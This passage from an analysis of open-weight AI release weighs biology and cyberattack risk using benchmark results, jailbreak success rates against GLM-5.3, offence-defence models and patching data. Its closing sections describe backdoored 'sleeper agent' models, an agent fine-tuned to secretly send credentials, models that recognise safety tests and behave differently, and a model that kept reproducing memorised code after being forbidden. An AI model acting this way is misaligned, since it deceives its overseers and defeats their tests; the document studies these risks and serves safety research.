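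For novices using 2025 models, the evidence supports the sceptics. Almost no one in the trial completed the core tasks, with or without AI, despite having a free laboratory, every material they needed and eight weeks of paid time. A real attacker would have to obtain these resources without attracting attention, and then do work the trial left out.

The argument is much weaker for people who already have the skill and the laboratory. If hands-on ability is the bottleneck, a model can most help the people who have it, and Anthropic's cases show that working scientists on sensitive projects go to some trouble to get access to strong models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which can carry out long computer tasks on their own, let expert users test and refine far more designs than before. That would let a skilled group attempt more than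 it otherwise could, and a trial of beginners cannot detect this effect. GovAI's examples are early ones, in which AI directs the experiments and people do the physical work.

GovAI expects that automated laboratories could one day let models run experiments and learn from the results, which would make laboratory work less of an obstacle for anyone with access to such a laboratory. Nobody knows when this will happen, and the operators could screen their customers. A developer who publishes weights because laboratory work is hard is relying on it staying hard for as long as people use the copies, although an old model will add less risk once stronger ones are available to download.

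## Cyberattacks

Hacking, unlike making a biological weapon, requires no laboratory skill or materials. An AI agent that controls a computer can carry out much of an attack itself, because it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. A good score on a realistic hacking test is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a good score on a virology exam. Testers have also examined the hacking ability of open-weight models much more closely than their ability in biology.

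### What the tests measure

The simplest tests check one skill at a time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's narrow tasks, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 it uses to compare models over time, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years of security work, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each.

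An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not intend. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can build exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US testing centre CAISI, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 milestones. The lowest include crashing the program, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Because the model is given the flaw, its score does not show whether it could have found one itself.

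AISI uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can combine many skills. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 sequential steps and starts with the attacker already inside the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI normally runs each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and reports the average number of steps completed. The steps vary in difficulty, so a model that reaches step 20 is not necessarily twice as good as one that reaches step 10.

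CAISI also combines several benchmarks into one score, using a method inspired by item response theory. The theory is used in school exams to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, which makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91 percent of the time.

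### The British estimate of the lag

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models that seemed most likely to lead in hacking in mid-2026, and looked for hosted models that had performed similarly. At all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

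Both models did worse on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they could not sustain a long plan.

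These results give the range of four to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is fairly good for narrow tasks but weaker for long attacks, where GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months falls inside the old range. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them.

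An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched models from before April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 percent of the available milestones, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

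### What an attack costs to run

Open-weight models were much cheaper than the hosted models they matched. AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices.

| Work | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on a simulated network | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One full run on a simulated network | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
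| One narrow task | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One narrow task | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

The figures for narrow tasks cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they apply to work the models already find easy. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose real costs may differ. The $1.19 run was cheap, but DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on the network than the hosted models did.

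DeepSeek V4-Pro's low price still makes a big difference to large-scale attackers on the tasks it can do reliably. For $1,000, an attacker could pay for 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal group looking for easy victims among thousands of small companies would care more about this price difference than about the hardest step of "The Last Ones".

### The joint test of Kimi K3

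Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the next strong open-weight model. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, in the days between its hosted launch and the release of its weights. They could run only a small selection of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
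| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution (of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network. Four publicly available hosted models had already completed the same attack, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

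K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, so it can complete the attack, but ten runs give only a rough idea of how often. The 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the true rate is one in ten, an attacker would pay for ten runs on average to get one success, and on a real network the nine failures could alert the victim.

K3 did not achieve code execution in any of 41 tasks, which is firmer evidence of a gap. Its true success rate on flaws of this kind is probably below about 7 percent, while the strongest American models succeeded on almost half. K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at exploit development but well short of the frontier. The institutes' overall cyber score for K3 is less certain than their scores for other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

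K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The hosted American models were not blocked either, but only because the institutes had arranged to test them without the outer filters that ordinary customers encounter.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than three weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights. Extra post-training had more than doubled GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and put it about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

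CAISI's comparison included American models that only vetted users could access. For everyone else, a model four months behind the best may have been the most capable hacking tool available without filters. Marginal risk depends on how a released model compares with the tools people could already use, which a lag behind the best models doesn't measure.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on ExploitBench, counting only complete, working exploits. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built one in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14 percent), a difference too small to show that either model is better. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open-weight model took about four months to catch up on this test.

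The 12 percent success rate doesn't show how many of the 41 flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit. The 410 attempts were presumably ten at each flaw, so the model could have exploited five flaws every time and the others never, or it could have succeeded occasionally at most of them. In the second case, an attacker who kept trying would eventually exploit most of the flaws. If the chance of success were 12 percent at every flaw, ten attempts at one flaw would produce at least one working exploit about 73 percent of the time. For an attacker who can retry on a private copy of the software, the number of different flaws a model can exploit matters more than its success rate per attempt.

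On a second, internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Four successes are few, but even a model that succeeds only occasionally is useful to an attacker.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model on real software in isolated environments:

- In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. It worked for about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention.
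- The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. It took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

These two cases suggest that the model can save an expert a lot of time. They are weaker evidence that it would help novices, because security researchers chose the targets and could tell whether the results were good. The Flash result is still worrying, because many people are slow to install updates, so attackers can exploit a flaw long after it becomes public.

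Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's built-in refusals 64 to 100 percent of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The 100 percent figure came from a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed.

### Irregular's attack scenarios

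The security research firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder test, with 13 scenarios in simulated networks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other, and recover when an approach failed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

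Hosted models have done far better. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that leading hosted models completed 12 of 12 in another. The sets of scenarios were not identical, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the gap between 23 and 90 percent is large.

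Irregular saw GLM-5.3 follow a progression it first saw in GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025, and then in the hosted models of 2026. If GLM-5.3 is near the beginning of that progression, it could be as much as eight months behind hosted models in long attacks. That would fit AISI's finding that open-weight models fall further behind as the work gets longer. It would also explain why GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview at building a single exploit but failed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios.

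### Why the estimates differ

Two more organisations have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber skills. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts to estimate the longest tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long human experts take. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study put open models 5.7 months behind, at a time when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were the strongest models. Epoch AI has a cyber index that combines about 15 benchmarks, mostly on building exploits, according to second-hand notes on the jc-aiwiki site. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on this index, six to seven months behind the hosted frontier.

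| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models of early 2026 | 291 tasks timed against experts | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

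CAISI and Epoch seem to disagree about how far GLM-5.3 lags behind the top hosted models, but most of the difference probably comes from counting back from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top hosted models "from 6-7 months ago", meaning late March to late April. If CAISI counted its four months back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, it reached mid-April, so both organisations placed the model level with the hosted models of about April 2026. By Epoch's method, the lag would have reached about eight months by early December, unless a newer open-weight model is better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

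When the strongest models are near the top of a benchmark's scale, a weaker model can seem to have caught up because the test has no harder questions left. Axios reported Z.ai figures in which GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, but Mythos Preview had already almost reached the maximum score, according to the jc-aiwiki notes. "The Last Ones" may soon have the same problem, since the best American models already average 28.5 of its 32 steps.

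Even scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. CAISI reported 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in one report and 24 percent in its joint report with AISI, while Z.ai reported 24.4 percent. A difference of about three points between tests of the same model is therefore normal. Z.ai's 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 is within three points of CAISI's 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, which supports Anthropic's finding that the two models are close. Neither score is comparable with Anthropic's 12 and 14 percent, because CAISI and Z.ai gave credit for partial progress and Anthropic counted only finished exploits.

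Testers also give models different amounts of computing time. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3-Codex from two million to ten million tokens, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the fivefold increase in tokens matched about ten months of progress. An attacker with a cheap open-weight model might make up for the lag by using more computing time, though the gain will not always be that large. GLM-5.3 completed 105 ExploitGym tasks with a two-hour limit and only 130 with a six-hour limit, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

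I estimate that when a strong open-weight model comes out, the lag is four to five months for short tasks and for building exploits, and closer to seven months for long attacks.

### How far the tests resemble real attacks

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a real company network. It has no defenders or security software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a path to the end, which a real network may not have. But an attacker can choose among thousands of real networks, some badly defended. K3's single completion is a reason to worry about those networks, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a bank with a security team watching for intruders.

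Models can also score well on security tests by recalling code they have memorized. In a test separate from its 13 scenarios, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review of the transcripts found that recalled code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, according to Help Net Security. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that was in the original. In some runs, memory only supported a finding the model had already reached, so not all of these successes depended on it.

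Cutting off internet access does not stop a model from reproducing memorised code, because the code is already in the weights. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in hosted models, so memorisation may inflate the scores of both open-weight and hosted models and affect the measured lag between them less than the scores themselves. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code after the researchers had explicitly forbidden it, which makes the model harder to test and to trust.

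Testing models on flaws that became public after they finished training reduces the chance that they have already seen the answers. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati and two colleagues at Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, tested eight models on 15 such flaws in one small web application. All the models had the same tools and no internet access. The study found that open-weight models still trailed the best hosted ones, but that the gap was narrow and closing. One small application is too little to generalise from, and Hacktron has a stake in the result because it wants cheaper models for its own product.

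Most of the other tests are small as well. ExploitBench covers one piece of software, only 8 of AISI's 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, and Irregular used 13 scenarios. Small suites can overstate or understate a model's ability, and a single lucky or unlucky run can change the result for a scenario.

Other testing choices make the models look weaker than they could be. AISI did not optimize its setup for the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, though this probably made little difference. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards.

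Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and it wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3. Its decision to restrict Mythos Preview also looks wiser if similar models are dangerous in the wrong hands. These interests are a good reason to treat its choice of examples with caution. Its central result is more credible because its capability findings broadly match CAISI's, and Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model it had tested. CAISI is a US government body, and the US is competing with China over AI, but Britain's AISI reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2.

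### Newer models and real attacks

It is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, is better at hacking than GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured only Kimi's general ability, and its hacking ability may lag further behind because Moonshot filtered its training data. Moonshot's own hacking score for the model comes from an internal benchmark, so outsiders cannot compare it with scores on ExploitBench or "The Last Ones".

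There is little public evidence of real attacks using open-weight models. The closest case is the attack on Taiwan's government, but the open-source agents used in it can also run on hosted models, so the attackers may not have used open weights. Nobody logs what people do with downloaded models, so the shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attackers are not using them.

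## Whether defenders benefit as much as attackers

The skills that make GLM-5.3 useful to attackers also make it useful to anyone with software to protect. A company can run the model on its own code to find flaws and fix them before attackers find them. If releasing a model's weights helps defenders as much as attackers, most of the security argument against releasing them no longer holds.

In their July 2026 letter, reported by CBS News, the companies that support open weights claimed that open models "broaden defensive capability" because defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. The reasoning is that honest users far outnumber attackers, so wide access gives a flaw-finding tool to many more people who would help than people who would do harm. Critics reply that equal help still favours the attacker, who needs only one opening in one system, while a defender has to close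 all of them everywhere. Both descriptions are accurate, so the remaining disagreement is about whether defenders can close the openings before attackers use them.

### What happens when both sides get better tools

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attack and defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. One of its cases is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about but defenders do not.

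In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D and closes them. The number of zero days the attacker expects to hold is

A × (N − D) ÷ N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender missed | Zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
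| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. As the tools keep improving, they help the defender, who can eventually find all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever a defender can eventually cover every point of attack. They doubt this is possible in missile defence, where more missiles on both sides probably just help the attacker. They left attacks with pathogens to future work.

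The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. This supports open release, since people using the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws.

The model also counts every flaw the defender finds as repaired. If the defender repairs only a fraction f of them, the attacker has A × (1 − f × D ÷ N) usable flaws. When f is below one half, that number keeps rising as both sides improve, and the later stage that favours the defender never arrives. How fast defenders repair flaws therefore matters at least as much as how well they find them.

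### When publication helps defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider when publishing research helps people guard against its misuse. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each can apply it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to spread that defence to everyone who needs it.

Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Physical systems can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some knowledge, such as the design of a uranium centrifuge, barely helps defenders at all.

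Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers' belief in openness came from computer security, where people routinely publish software flaws after warning the manufacturer. They tentatively concluded that publication is less likely to help defence in AI than in computer security. A flaw report shows the manufacturer what to repair, whereas published weights give everyone a way to search all software for flaws without showing maintainers where to look.

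They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. In their view, researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This guards against small marginal risks adding up.

### Using the lag to prepare

Later writers have concentrated on what society can do before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". It argues that the first model with some ability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so trying to keep the ability scarce permanently would be intrusive and would fail. During the buffer, though, governments and companies know what attackers will soon have and can prepare for it.

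Many of these preparations need no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for them as a complement to controls on models, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts them into avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm and repairing the damage afterwards.

Toner supports the present practice of keeping new frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later, because it lengthens the buffer before new capabilities become widely available. She admits that the buffer could still be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Something close to that happened in 2026, when two months of extra training on an existing base model more than doubled its exploit-building score.

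### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with the help of an earlier Claude model.

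Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6 percent were real, though only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14 percent). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the share at 6 percent (97 of 1,596) across flaws of every severity. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

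The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a fair answer on both points, since researchers by convention keep a flaw private for up to 90 days so that users can update, and most of the reports were still within that period. But this also meant that outsiders had to take the total of 10,000 flaws largely on trust.

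The head start was short, even though Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. Fasano and colleagues treated GLM-5.3, which came within five months of Mythos Preview, as the first open-weight model comparable to it.

### How long repairs take

A single flaw can easily be repaired within a lag of four to seven months. Anthropic found that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and researchers usually wait about 45 more days before publishing the details, for a total of about two months.

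The main difficulty is the number of flaws. Anthropic estimated that its scan of open-source software had already found nearly 3,900 serious ones. Even if maintainers had fixed the first 75 in a single month, they would need more than four years to fix the rest at that rate. They will probably speed up, since the May figures cover only the first weeks, but they would have to work about ten times faster to finish within five months. If the share stayed at 14 percent, the modified formula would leave the attacker with 86 of every 100 flaws, even if both sides had found them all.

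Companies that repair their own code fix flaws faster than volunteer projects do. Business customers used a weaker Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI tools that write and test patches could therefore help volunteer projects more than tools that find additional flaws.

After a maintainer publishes a patch, users still have to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, though some of the rest will update automatically without one. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Meanwhile, attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, and Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 Flash showed that they could then build an exploit cheaply.

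Murphy and Stone argue that many badly protected firms have been safe only because attacking them was not worth a skilled criminal's time. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2 percent chance of earning $20,000, an average return of $400. A criminal would not spend $1,000 of skilled labour on it, but might well spend $46, the cost of one GLM-5.2 run on AISI's simulated network. The firm becomes a worthwhile target even though its defences have not changed. These firms also gain least from open weights, because they have nobody to run the model and act on its findings.

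Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out that by 6 October, six weeks after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*). This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions about attacks, since misuse of downloaded models is hard to trace and six weeks is not long for criminals to adopt a new tool.

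### Open weights in defenders' hands

The best example of open weights helping a defender is Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion. After hosted models blocked its analysis, the company turned to GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express. This gave it a working tool during the emergency, when applying for special access to a hosted model might have taken too long.

The Hugging Face case gives weaker support for releasing the strongest models. The company was investigating an attack by some of OpenAI's most advanced agents, and it managed with an open-weight model that was months behind the frontier. Analysing an attack seems to take less ability than carrying one out. Developers of hosted models can also help by loosening their filters for defenders. Anthropic had already begun to do this for security professionals whose work it verifies, although such schemes favour people with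 recognised employers.

Z.ai also used its systems for defence before it released GLM-5.3. Working with Chinese security teams, it found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to My Big Plunge. At the launch on 14 August, 53 of the 2,436 flaws, about 2 percent, were public. Keeping the others secret was responsible while Z.ai notified the projects, and some maintainers may have fixed their software without announcing it.

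But Z.ai released the weights 11 days later, well short of the usual 90 days. Anyone could then run the model on the same projects and might find the same flaws. Overlap between the flaws each side finds helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it helps attackers when the defender has found a flaw and not yet repaired it.

GLM-5.3's abilities lean slightly towards defence. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, in Z.ai's own tests, the model matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws but scored about 24 points lower at turning them into working attacks. Defenders need some exploit-building skill to prove that a flaw is serious, but they can repair many flaws without it.

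A column in Lawfare, a publication on security law, calls the effort to keep such models from attackers "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should strengthen computer systems instead. That may be right in the long run, but it does not mean developers should release weights immediately, because those systems are still full of known, unrepaired flaws.

### Biology

Amodei thinks the balance will be much worse in biology. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". Some published work supports him. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds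 that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model, in which case keeping the best models for defenders would not be enough.

Biological defence also lacks the advantages of software defence. Nobody can send the population an automatic update, and decades of research have produced no vaccine against HIV. Vaccine makers cannot prepare for every possible pathogen, so defenders may never cover every threat.

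Amodei may be wrong about the speed of the attack, because a lack of laboratory skill and materials still holds most people back, though it holds trained scientists back much less.

The other reply is that defence can begin before an attack, without waiting for a vaccine. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. These measures also work against natural pandemics and are worth starting now, but they are a weak reason to publish a dangerous model before they are in place, which would take longer than a lag of several months.

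Biological defenders also need downloadable weights less than software defenders do. Vaccine companies, public laboratories and health agencies are relatively few and easy to identify, so a developer that hosts its own model can give them special access. This would still leave out some researchers in countries that such developers do not serve. Software defenders include millions of small firms and unpaid programmers, whom no developer could vet one by one.

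### What an assessor should measure

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side is ahead is not very useful, since the aim is to shift the balance towards defence either way. Similarly, the practical question for a release is how much the weights would help each side. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for measurable indicators but leaves their development to future work, though the evidence above suggests some.

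| Quantity | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Working exploits per dollar, on flaws the model has not seen | Laboratory success of trained people with and without the model |
| Help to defenders | Correct patches per hour of a maintainer's time | Time saved in developing tests, treatments and vaccines |
| Speed of protection | Share of serious flaws that users have actually patched | Time to detect an outbreak and supply most of a population |
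| Alternatives to release | Vetted access, and how many defenders it would miss | Vetted access for laboratories and health agencies |
| Protection outside the model | Automatic updates and two-factor authentication | DNA order screening and stockpiles |

In software, a developer can act on these measurements. Before release, it can run its model on widely used programs, report the flaws it finds and count how many are repaired. Z.ai did the first two but set a fixed release date. It could have waited until maintainers had repaired a stated share of the 1,097 more serious flaws, with a time limit so that one neglected project could not delay the release indefinitely.

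The developer of a biology model has no equivalent list of flaws to work through. Delaying release by a few weeks gives it time for testing but does almost nothing for public defences, which depend on governments and take years to build. It therefore has to judge the release by the protection in place on the day, including whether DNA suppliers are still free to skip the checks.

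## Hidden misalignment in weights that cannot be corrected

The dangers in biology and hacking come mainly from users who intend harm. A misaligned model, one with tendencies its developer did not intend, can also fail people who use it honestly. A coding assistant might delete files its user told it to keep, or report that it ran a test when it did not.

Developers can correct misalignment before release if they detect it. With open weights, it may go undetected until people have downloaded copies that the developer cannot update.

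### Why thousands of clean tests prove little

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong, such as wiping a database, once in every 100,000 uses. Its developer runs 10,000 tests that resemble ordinary use. Each test has a 0.99999 chance of going well, so the chance that all of them do is

0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905

The developer has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then use the model 100 million times, the failure will happen about 1,000 times.

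A developer would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, OpenAI checked the model's alignment in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A set of 54,000 tests would miss a failure this rare about 58 percent of the time. If n tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For 10,000 tests, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

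If those 100 million uses take 100 days, the failure happens about ten times a day. On a hosted service, customers' complaints all reach the same company, which can search its logs for similar cases and then patch or withdraw the model. Doing so after 20 days prevents about 800 of the 1,000 failures. With downloaded weights, the ten failures a day happen on different organisations' machines, so the pattern takes longer to notice. Even if the developer also posted a corrected file after 20 days and half of all use moved to it at once, about 400 more failures would follow in the remaining 80 days. Failures would continue for as long as people ran the old copies.

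This calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Two kinds of flaw break that assumption.

### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. If no test contains the trigger, the behaviour will not appear in testing, however many tests the developer runs.

An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. A huge training set therefore protects against poisoning less than one might expect.

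*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that were helpful in evaluations but switched to harmful behaviour on a cue, such as the current year in their background instructions. The behaviour persisted through safety training. If the cue is a year, tests run before then will miss the behaviour unless testers change the date they give the model. From 1 January of that year, any use can set it off.

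*SilentCall* (2026) extends the idea to agents. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that one in each pair included a 2026 date and an extra command that sent login credentials to an outsider. The agent then gave its user the same reply whether or not the 2026 date was present. Checking only the replies would therefore reveal nothing, but a separate program that checks the agent's commands might detect the problem.

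In these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The results show that such flaws are possible and hard to notice, but they are not evidence that any leading open-weight model contains one.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave better during tests without anyone intending it to. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60 percent of cases, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did so in 39 percent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had shown almost none of this awareness a few months earlier.

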